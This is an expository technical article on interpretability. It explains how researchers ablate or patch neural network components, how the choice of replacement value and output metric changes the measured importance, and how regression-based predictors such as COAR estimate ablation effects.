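# Learned predictors of ablation effects and component importance in neural networks

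## Components, ablation and the quantity to be predicted

A trained neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through a very large number of small computations, and training does not label what any of them does. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, often find out which parts matter by disabling (ablating) a part, running the network again and measuring the change. A large network has too many parts to test each one on every input, let alone every combination of parts. A predictor of ablation effects is an auxiliary model that researchers train on a sample of these experiments to estimate the results of the rest. Some predictors are linear regressions with one coefficient per part. Others are neural networks, including language models that answer questions about what an intervention inside another model would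 do.

### Components

A component is a part of a network that the experimenter treats as one unit. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) define a component as any node with trained parameters in the network's computation graph. Each node in this graph computes a result from the outputs of earlier nodes and passes it on.

Many such graphs can describe the same network. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the components might be whole layers, attention heads (units that carry information from one position in the text to another), MLP blocks (which process each position separately), neurons or single weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, which need not correspond to any head or neuron.

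The choice of components determines their number, N, which varies widely. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Shah and colleagues count 2,306 convolution filters (small pattern detectors that slide across an image) in one image classifier, 22,720 in a larger one, and 82,944 weight-matrix rows in a vision transformer. Bushnaq and colleagues split a language model with only 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces, though about three quarters of them do almost nothing.

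### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means disabling it during a run. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to do this. A gate, equal to 1 or 0, multiplies the output of each head or MLP block before that output joins the residual stream, the running sum that later layers take as input. A gate of 0 removes the component's contribution at every position in the text. The learned weights don't change, so setting the gate back to 1 undoes the ablation. An experimenter can also replace the output with a value other than zero, such as the component's average output, and the choice affects the result.

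After a component is ablated, the rest of the network still runs, but on altered numbers. Shah and colleagues therefore warn against equating ablation with removal. Ablation moves the network's activations, the numbers its components produce during a run, away from their usual range, and the experiment measures how the network responds to that change.

Patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

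1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, with one component's activation restored from the first run.

If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, that component probably matters for the answer. Researchers can also do the reverse and insert a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the model stops answering "Paris". This version is more similar to ablation.

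Patching is more selective than ablation because the choice of second prompt determines which information the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which components deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows which ones represent the language of the sentence. Ablating a component would disturb both kinds of information.

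### Turning importance into a number

Measuring the effect of either intervention requires choosing an output to compare. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Their main measure was the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model favours the right name, and it averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. If ablating a head reduced the average to 2.56, the head's importance on this measure would be 1.

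Subtracting one logit from the other cancels any effect that raises both names' logits equally, such as that of a component that only signals that a name should come next. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer because components add to logits. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. For patching, Zhang and Nanda divide the recovered logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Shah and colleagues use a similar measure for image classifiers, the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the right class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones.

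An ablation effect measures how much a component matters but does not show what the component does, so even a perfect predictor of ablation effects would not reveal a component's role. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) identifies five attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose ablation lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time sums by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Quirke then moved the leading head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control patch that left the operation unchanged raised it by 1.338, so the head was not acting as a switch for addition.

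### Masks, single effects and joint effects

A mask is a list of N entries, one per component, with 1 for each component that stays and 0 for each one the experimenter ablates in that run. The ablation fraction is the share of zeros. Once the network, input, ablation method and output measure are fixed, each mask m gives one number, f(m). A predictor has to learn this function f. Shah and colleagues describe the task as finding a much simpler function g that estimates f(m) from the same mask without running the ablation.

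Two quantities come straight from f:

- The **single effect** of a component is f(all ones) minus f(all ones except a zero for that component).
- The **joint effect** of a set of components is f(all ones) minus f(all ones except zeros for every member of the set).

A positive effect means the output fell. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, likewise treat a component's importance as the gap in performance between the full model and the model without it. Effects can also be negative. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that reduce the model's preference for the correct name, so disrupting them increases the logit difference.

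A small invented network shows how far single and joint effects can diverge, and it will serve as the running example. It has three components, A, B and C, with switches a, b and c (1 for kept, 0 for ablated), and its output is

y = 6(a + b − ab) + 2c.

The bracket equals 1 if at least one of A and B is on and 0 if both are off, so A and B are substitutes. C adds 2 regardless of A and B.

| a | b | c | Ablated | Output y | Fall from the intact output |
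|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | A | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | B | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | C | 6 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | A, B | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | A, C | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | B, C | 6 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | A, B, C | 0 | 8 |

Removing A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both causes a drop of 6 units. Removing C causes a drop of 2. Testing the components one at a time would suggest that only C matters, even though A and B together supply 6 of the 8 units. Those 6 units are an interaction, the part of a joint effect that the sum of the separate effects leaves out.

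Philosophers of causation call this pattern overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the standard example: Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing one throw makes no difference. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated exact, simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. In these models, several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has some visible share in it.

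Backup behaviour is better documented. Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads they had identified as copying the right name to the output. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Similarly, GPT-2 small could still do the task after ablating any one MLP block except the first, but not after ablating all the blocks after the first. A and B in the example are an extreme case, and compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups compensated for about 0.7 of the lost effect, so ablating the original component still showed 0.3 of its effect.

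Researchers disagree about how to explain these cases. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) treats backups as dormant components and finds them by measuring how much a candidate's effect grows when the primary components are ablated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some later components oppose an earlier one all along, and that ablating the earlier one only removes that opposition. On both accounts, ablating a single component can understate its contribution.

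### The cost of measuring everything

Measuring the effect of ablating each of N components alone takes N runs, plus one run of the intact network. Measuring every combination takes 2^N runs, which is 8 for the example. Quirke tested every combination within selected sets of five heads in real models, using 31 ablations per set. Doing the same for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take about 2 × 10^43 runs. Restricting the search to pairs reduces the number of runs, but the 22,720 filters in Shah and colleagues' larger classifier still form about 258 million pairs. All of these counts are for one input.

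For the largest models, even N runs are too many. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each neuron of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, separately at each position in the text, so a single prompt of 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion components. Measuring the single effects for that one prompt would take a month at a thousand runs per second.

All the predictors that learn from ablations use a sample of the possible ablations, but random sampling can miss extreme cases. Wang and colleagues had isolated a circuit of 26 heads that seemed to perform the name task, and wanted to check that it would keep behaving like the full model when they removed any subset of those heads from both. There were too many subsets to try them all. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small discrepancies between the circuit and the full model. A greedy search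 that built up the worst subset one head at a time found discrepancies of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. A predictor trained and tested on random masks could therefore score very well and still be wrong about such subsets.

### What a predictor has to get right

The basic test of a predictor is faithfulness, meaning how closely its predictions match real ablations. Measuring it requires running some ablations that were not used in training. In a small example, Quirke ablated the chosen heads directly, but also ran 256 random masks, each with 32 heads off, and fitted a regression that could give a nonzero weight to at most 20 heads per task. The regression recovered the dominant head for arithmetic in Qwen and the top head for digit problems in Llama, but it did not recover all of the five-head sets that direct ablation had confirmed.

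A predictor may be accurate under the conditions it was trained on and still fail at a higher ablation fraction, on other inputs, or after further training has changed the network. In the example, someone who had seen only the first four rows of the table would have no reason to suspect that A and B matter.

Whether a predictor can replace the experiment depends partly on how the result will be used. Kramár and colleagues rank components using estimates that need little compute, then patch the top-ranked ones to check them, so a component wrongly ranked near the top leads to only one extra run. Wrongly ranking a component near the bottom is more serious, because nobody checks it afterwards. Predictions must be more reliable still if they are used to decide which of thousands of components to delete. The runs needed to train the predictor also reduce any compute it saves.

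There are several ways to make such estimates. Shah and colleagues ablate random subsets of components and fit a regression with one coefficient per component. Interaction models add terms for groups of components. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) extracts these terms from decision trees fitted to masked runs. Shapley values average a component's contribution over all the orders in which the components could be added. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes them as importance scores for neurons. Gradient methods such as attribution patching, which Kramár and colleagues examine and improve, estimate the effect of patching every component from two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues train a network, called a causal importance function, to predict for each input how far each piece of a model's weights can be ablated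 without changing the output. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a language model as an explainer model, which answers questions about a patch by predicting whether the output will change, and to what.

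## Choosing what to ablate, how, and what to measure

For a given network, the function f that a predictor learns depends on which components the experimenter ablates, how they ablate them and which output they measure. Collecting more ablations with the same choices gives a more precise estimate of f but doesn't remove this dependence.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six choices in designing an ablation experiment on a transformer: the size of the components, whether to ablate a whole component or one connection between two, the replacement value, the positions in the text, whether to start from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and which set of components to ablate. They compared seven published studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

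### The size of a component

The same regression can run on components of very different sizes. Shah and colleagues use filters and weight-matrix rows as components, and in the language model Phi-2 they use blocks of ten weight vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues use simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row of numbers.

The size of the ablated components affects what an ablation can reveal. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested five language models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each prompt, they picked the top 10% of components by a gradient-based estimate of importance, then kept those picked for at least half of a task's prompts. When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the kept set covered a median of 88.6% of a prompt's picks, but zeroing it hurt its own task only 0.7 percentage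 points more than zeroing another task's set. When the components were single neurons, the kept set covered only 3.9% of a prompt's picks, but ablating it hurt its own task far more than the other tasks.

Li and Subramani's results suggest a trade-off for anyone training a predictor, though they did not train one themselves. The effects of ablating heads and blocks should carry over well from one prompt to the next but reveal little about the task, and the reverse should hold for neurons.

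### What takes the activation's place

Most ablations overwrite a component's activation with something else. The common replacements are:

- zero (zero ablation);
- the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs (mean ablation);
- its activation on another input (resample ablation, which is the same operation as patching);
- the original value plus random noise (Gaussian noise), usually added to the vectors that represent the words at the model's first layer;
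- the constant that does the least damage (optimal ablation).

These methods can give the same component very different scores. Suppose that C, which adds 2 to the output in the running example, instead adds 1 on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half, and that we measure damage as the mean squared change in output. Zero ablation changes the output by 1 or 3, so the damage is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Mean ablation inserts a 2, which is always off by 1, so the damage is 1. Resampling inserts the right value half the time and is off by 2 otherwise, so the damage is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

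Zero ablation scores highest here because it removes both C's average contribution and the part that varies. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output the same way. It uses zero ablation because mean ablations often barely separated one group of heads from another in early tests.

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation to remove this arbitrariness. They replace the activation of a component A with the constant

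a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M_A(x, a), M(x) ) ],

where E averages over the inputs x of a task, M(x) is the intact model's output, M_A(x, a) is the output with A's activation fixed at a, and L is the loss, which measures how far apart the two outputs are. The component's importance is the loss that remains at a*. There is generally no direct formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. In the example, a* is 2, the same as the mean. If a later layer squared C's value before it reached the output, the best constant would instead be √5, about 2.24.

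They justify taking the minimum by distinguishing two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information about the input that later layers needed. It can also feed those layers misleading information, which they call spoofing. The model may then treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all insert a value that does not depend on the current input, so they all delete the same information, and any damage beyond the optimum must come from spoofing. No such method can do less damage than a*, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

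Li and Janson measured the difference on GPT-2 small's name-completion task. For the median head or MLP block, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. They also ranked components by each method and compared the rankings with one obtained by patching in activations from the same sentence with other names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

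However, optimal ablation is hard to use for joint effects because the best constant for one component depends on which others are missing. Li and Janson could not use the method with a search that tests connections one by one, because every candidate set would need new constants. Training a predictor on thousands of random masks would present the same problem. Fixing one constant per component in advance would make the runs feasible, but those constants would not be optimal for most masks.

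### How far the scores move

Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit for the name task by mean-ablating the heads outside it, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues reran the test with other reasonable settings. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised this percentage. Resampling instead of mean ablation lowered it, as did ablating at every position in the text. Some combinations gave results above 100%, and others gave results below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. Using more prompts to compute the mean also raised the percentage.

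One of their examples shows why no single setting is correct. It uses a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its workings are known exactly. The model computes the share of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection looks essential under zero ablation, which destroys the positions and makes the model fail, but useless under resampling, which replaces the positions with identical ones. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but the answer key was based on zero ablation while the methods used or approximated resampling. All three scored perfectly when they worked on connections and were graded against a resampling key.

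Later studies find that zero and mean ablation give more similar results in many newer models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under each method when ablating the units most involved in grammatical agreement. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five models are very close to zero, so the two ablations insert nearly the same value, whereas GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero. Li and Subramani likewise found a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing weights with their overall average also had almost the same effect as zeroing them. Miller and colleagues' main case and Li and Janson's comparison both come from GPT-2, so they may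 overstate the problem for other models.

Even when the effects of two kinds of ablation are highly correlated, their sizes can differ. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated small sets of neurons in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ablating one set lowered accuracy by 1.8 points with mean ablation and 3.7 with zero ablation, although both affected the set's own domain more than others. A predictor trained on one kind of ablation might therefore rank components correctly for the other but misjudge the size of the effects by a factor of two.

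The replacement value can also change how components rank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested whether single ablations can identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small. It scored each ranking by the probability that a backup head ranks above a non-backup head, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. Ablating the primary heads first raised it to at least 0.941 with every replacement tested, so in this case the choice of which components to ablate together mattered more than the replacement value.

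"Resampling" also covers more than one method. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies features, the mostly inactive units of an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's activations. In GPT-2, its measure of how many top-50 features are shared was 4.0% when resampling could switch inactive features on and 83.0% when it left them at zero.

### What to measure

Probabilities saturate because they cannot go below 0 or above 1. In the running example, let y be the logit difference between two possible answers, so that the probability of the right one is 1/(1 + e^−y). Ablating C in the intact network lowers y from 8 to 6, and the probability falls by 0.2 percentage points. If A and B are already off, ablating C lowers y from 2 to 0, and the probability falls by 38 points. C contributes 2 logits in both cases, but its effect on the probability depends on whether A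 and B are on. A predictor of probabilities would have to learn this interaction, which is absent from the logits.

The same limit can hide a component. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. In one test, corrupting the prompt had already cut the probability of the right name to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two heads known to work against the right name had an effect of −0.022, which missed the cutoff of about −0.027. When they measured the logit difference instead, they detected both heads.

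Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer flips, so it misses small effects and needs many inputs. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, ran every ablation on 50,000 images. Ablating the least important block in their smallest MambaVision model, an image classifier, changed accuracy by 0.08 percentage points, or 40 images. Li and Subramani used 200 test prompts, so a single answer changes accuracy by half a percentage point.

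Loss responds to small changes, but it mixes confidence with correctness. Kousar and Zia found blocks whose removal raised the average probability of the correct class but lowered accuracy. Loss measured against the correct labels can fall when a harmful component is removed. Li and Janson instead measure loss against the intact model's output, so any change counts as damage, even if it improves the model's predictions.

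The logit difference and the correct-class margin keep the sign of an effect and, unlike probability, have no floor or ceiling. With the margin, however, f has a kink wherever an ablation changes which wrong class scores highest.

Circuit scores also depend on how they are averaged across prompts. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentage recovered for each prompt and then averaged the percentages than when they divided one average by another. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Those few prompts would heavily influence a predictor trained on such ratios.

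### Ablation is not removal

Later layers learned to work only with normal activations, so their reaction to an ablation depends partly on how abnormal the replacement is.

Zero can be an especially unusual activation for a neuron. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* studies models judging whether statements are true, and places each ablation on a scale where 1 is a neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the opposite version of the statement, and 0 is the midpoint. If a neuron has activation 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false version, setting it to zero puts the true statement at −4, far past the −1 of a swap, and the false one at +4, which exaggerates the signal for "false". If the activations were 4.1 and 3.9, the same ablation would land at −40 and +40.

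Noise can disrupt a mechanism as well as hide information from it. In the name task, Zhang and Nanda found that the heads that copy the right name normally give it 58% of their attention. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping names, these heads kept their usual pattern with the names reversed. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the heads that direct their attention recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. In GPT-2 XL, the middle MLP layers' peak effect on factual recall was also two to five times as high with noise as with a swap. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible.

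Even patching with natural values can produce unnatural combinations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer's normal activations are pairs of numbers filling a circle of radius r. Taking the first number from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. They also built a small network in which shifting an activation by the average difference between two classes flips the decision as intended, but in one case only by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input. The flipped decision could then be mistaken for evidence of how the network normally tells the classes apart. Grant and colleagues add that a shift is often harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which it moves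 the activations.

Kousar and Zia measured how much of an ablation's damage could come from merely shifting a block's output. Mean ablation shifts the output by some vector. Their control adds the same vector with its entries shuffled, so the shift has the same size and location but no longer matches what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled shift lowered it by the same amount to within 0.02 points. Shifts of equal relative size lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one block and 0.08 at another, so the damage depended mostly on where the shift was applied. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, which shows that the control can detect a difference.

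A predictor trained on single-block ablations of MambaVision could thus match every new measurement and still show only where the network is fragile. Joint ablations are more informative. Removing all the attention blocks together caused a 20.6-point drop, about 7 times the sum of their single effects. Shuffled shifts that stayed aligned with one another caused a drop only 2.5 times the sum of their single effects, so most of the extra damage came from losing what the blocks compute.

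How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to delete a block and run the network without retraining it needs to know the damage, whatever its cause. If the network will be retrained, later layers can adapt to the shift, so a score that mostly reflects fragility may pick the wrong blocks. Such a score is also poor evidence about what a block computes.

| Choice | Question it answers | Typical failure |
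|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Which large parts does the model rely on? | The same parts matter for every task |
| Neurons | Which small parts does this task use? | The answer changes from prompt to prompt |
| Zero ablation | What happens without any of the component's output? | Later layers receive abnormal values |
| Mean ablation | What does the varying part of the output contribute? | The result depends on the reference inputs |
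| Resample ablation | What does information specific to this input contribute? | Another input's information misleads later layers |
| Gaussian noise | Which components can restore the answer to a damaged prompt? | Noise disrupts the mechanism under study |
| Optimal ablation | How well could the model do without this information? | Joint ablations need new constants |
| Probability | How likely is the right answer? | Effects vanish near 0 and 1 |
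| Accuracy | How many answers change? | Small effects disappear or drown in noise |
| Loss | How far does the output move from the labels or the intact model? | Changes in confidence look like changes in ability |
| Logit difference or margin | How strongly does the model prefer the right answer to a rival? | Changes to other answers go unseen |

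## Fitting a linear predictor to random ablations

The simplest predictor gives every component one number and adds up the numbers of the components that stay. For a mask m with entries m_1 to m_N, it predicts the output

g(m) = b + w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + … + w_N m_N,

where b, the intercept, is the predicted output with everything ablated and w_i is the coefficient of component i. Researchers estimate these numbers by regression:

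1. Fix the network, the input, the ablation method and the output measure.
2. Draw a random mask, either by switching off each component independently with probability p or by switching off a fixed share of them.
3. Run the network with those components ablated and record the output f(m).
4. Repeat until there are M pairs of masks and outputs.
5. Find the b and coefficients that minimise the sum of (f(m) − g(m))² over the M pairs.
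6. Draw new masks, run those as well, and compare the outputs with the predictions.

A large positive coefficient means the output tends to be lower in runs without that component, so researchers read the coefficients as importance scores. The predicted drop in output from ablating several components together is the sum of their coefficients. The procedure requires running the network but not computing gradients.

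### Lesion studies of small networks

Neuroscientists call ablations lesions, and an early form of this regression was designed to find neurons that lesioning one at a time can miss because they have a backup. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, lesioned several neurons at once in small simulated networks and fitted a predictor to the resulting performance. The predictor passes the weighted sum through a curve h that never decreases, giving h(c_1 m_1 + … + c_N m_N), where c_i is the contribution of neuron i. The algorithm alternates between fitting the curve with the contributions fixed and adjusting the contributions with the curve fixed, until the error stops falling.

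They tried it on a ten-neuron network they had built with redundancy and feedback. They trained on 64 of its 1,024 possible masks, which lesioned either few neurons or nearly all of them. On 230 test masks, the predictions correlated at 0.998 with the measured performance. Lesioning one neuron at a time had missed the three neurons with redundant roles, but the regression assigned each of them a clear contribution.

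Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also tested three networks that had evolved to control simulated agents as they foraged and navigated. The correlations were between 0.992 and 0.9999. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, a later study of such controllers, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) found that a method of this kind predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than predictions based on single lesions did. They applied it to the connections between neurons as well as to the neurons.

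The curve h can represent some redundancy that a plain sum cannot. It can describe a ceiling that all the ablated components share, but not redundancy between only two of them. In the running example, if C always stays on, the output is 2 with A and B both off and 8 otherwise. A curve that rises from 2 to 8 and then stays flat fits this exactly. Once C can also be off, no curve works. Having only B on gives 6 and having only C on gives 2, so B would need a larger contribution than C. But A and C together give 8 while A and B together give 6, so C would also need a larger contribution than B.

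### What a coefficient measures

Suppose the experimenter fits the plain sum to the running example, y = 6(a + b − ab) + 2c, and switches each component off with probability one half. With enough masks, the coefficients of A, B and C come out as 3, 3 and 2, and the intercept as 1.5. If the probability is 0.1 instead, the coefficients for the same network are 0.6, 0.6 and 2, and the intercept is 4.86.

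| Ablated | Actual output | Predicted, p = 0.5 | Predicted, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 9.5 | 8.06 |
| A | 8 | 6.5 | 7.46 |
| C | 6 | 7.5 | 6.06 |
| A, B | 2 | 3.5 | 6.86 |
| A, C | 6 | 4.5 | 5.46 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 1.5 | 4.86 |

The fit at one half correctly predicts an effect of 6 for removing A and B together, but it predicts 3 for removing A alone, when the true effect is 0. The fit at 0.1 is closer for A alone, at 0.6, but it predicts 1.2 for removing both. No coefficients could get all of these right, because A and B would each need a coefficient of 0, while the two coefficients would have to sum to 6.

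A common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the output that the predictor accounts for. At 0.5, R² is 0.71. At 0.1, it is 0.59, and most of that comes from C, the only component whose effect doesn't depend on the others.

A short derivation explains why the coefficients move. When the entries of a mask are independent, the least-squares coefficient of component i does not depend on the other coefficients, and with unlimited masks it equals

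w_i = Cov(f, m_i) / Var(m_i).

Each entry is 0 with probability p, so Var(m_i) = p(1 − p). The covariance works out as p(1 − p) times the difference between the average output with component i on and the average output with it off. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, which leaves

w_i = E[f | m_i = 1] − E[f | m_i = 0].

The masks of the other components have the same distribution in both averages, so the coefficient is the average change from switching component i on, over random masks of everything else. Switching A on adds 6 if B is off and nothing if B is on, and B is off with probability p, so A's coefficient is 6p. C adds 2 whatever else is missing, so its coefficient is 2 for any p.

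As the ablation fraction p approaches 0, the coefficients approach the single effects, because nearly everything else is intact. As p approaches 1, they approach what each component adds when it is the only one left, which for A is the full 6. When p is one half, every mask of the other components has equal weight, and the coefficient is the Banzhaf value from game theory. If the true function has no interactions, p makes no difference, but otherwise a coefficient quoted without p is incomplete.

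### Large image and language models

Shah and colleagues call their version of the procedure COAR, for component attribution via regression. It minimises the squared error in step 5 without applying a nonlinear function to the sum. Every mask ablates the same share of components, chosen at random, and ablating a filter or a row means setting its weights to zero. The output is the correct-class margin. COAR repeats the whole procedure for each input, so each image or text has its own coefficients.

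If every mask switches off the same share of components, all the masks contain the same number of ones. Raising every coefficient by the same amount and lowering the intercept to match then does not change the predictions for these masks. The data therefore determine the differences between coefficients, and hence their ranking, but not their overall level. Switching components off independently avoids this problem.

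In the image experiments, Shah and colleagues used 50,000 masks for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 100,000 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and 200,000 for a vision transformer also trained on ImageNet. They then drew new masks, computed the correlation between predicted and measured margins for each image, and averaged these correlations over images.

| Network | Components | Masks per input | Masks per component | Ablated | Average correlation |
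|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 21.7 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 100,000 | 4.4 | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 200,000 | 3.1 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 100,000 | 1.8 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

The GPT-2 components are single weight vectors, and the output is the margin averaged over every token in a story. The correlation is higher for GPT-2 than for the CIFAR-10 model despite far fewer masks per component, so the number of masks is not the main reason the correlations differ between these networks. Averaging over tokens may help by smoothing abrupt changes at individual words.

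On ImageNet, Shah and colleagues compared COAR with leave-one-out, which measures the effect of ablating each component alone and adds these effects to predict joint ones. With 5% of the ResNet-50's filters ablated, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for leave-one-out. Three gradient-based methods did worse than leave-one-out. Squaring the correlations suggests that COAR can account for roughly 42% of the variation and leave-one-out for roughly 12%.

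Leave-one-out needs only 22,720 ablations for this network, against COAR's 100,000. It measures the effect of removing each filter alone exactly, so someone who wants only those effects should use it and skip the regression. COAR uses its runs to estimate the average effect of removing a filter when over a thousand others are also missing, as they are in the test.

COAR also kept its advantage with fewer masks. On ImageNet, it still gave better predictions with a fifth of the masks, about 20,000, which is fewer than leave-one-out needs. On CIFAR-10, it stayed ahead with a tenth of the masks, though 5,000 is still more than twice the number of filters. Cutting the CIFAR-10 masks to a fifth lowered the correlation only from about 0.7 to 0.65, so more masks would probably add little. Interactions between filters are a more likely reason that the correlation stays well below 1.

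A correlation of 0.65 is useful for comparing large random ablations, but individual coefficients may still be wrong for a particular purpose. In the running example, the fit at one half has a correlation of 0.84 with the true outputs but gives A a single effect of 3 instead of 0. Shah and colleagues also test the coefficients in a different way, by using them to choose which filters to delete.

The approach can do even better when the ablation is gentler. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied ten models that answer questions about pictures, and asked each to name the main object in a photograph. Their ablation replaces what a head reads from the image with an average over 100 other images, but doesn't change how the head processes text. The output is the logit of the model's answer, rescaled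 to be 0 when every head is ablated and 1 when none is.

Ablating one head at a time revealed little, since in 80% of cases no head in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 accounted for more than 5% of the logit. Kim and colleagues then ablated a random 75% of the heads, 10,000 times per image, and fitted the regression to four fifths of the runs. On the remaining fifth, the average R² was above 0.77 and the average correlation above 0.88 for every model.

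They also used the coefficients to rank the heads. Starting with all heads ablated, they switched heads back on from the largest coefficient down until they recovered 80% of the logit. This took fewer heads than ranking them by single effect or by attention to the image. The result is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because the heads switched on were the highest-ranked ones rather than a random set. The method took 0.81 GPU-hours per image for LLaVA, or about 160 for the 200 images in the study.

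### Fewer runs than components

If only a few components matter, a regression can find them with fewer runs than there are components. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that a model needs for a skill such as arithmetic. Compressed sensing methods recover a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of combined measurements. Here the signal is the list of head effects, and each measurement comes from one random ablation.

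The method rests on two assumptions:

- **Sparsity**: only k of the N heads matter much for the task, with k far smaller than N.
- **Additivity**: the effect of ablating several heads is roughly the sum of their separate effects, at least for the few that matter, so that interactions can count as noise.

Under these conditions, the number of measurements needed in theory is proportional to k log(N/k). For five important heads out of 1,024, k log(N/k) is about 27, but the constant that multiplies it is unspecified. Bair and colleagues use the result as motivation and do not claim that language models satisfy it exactly.

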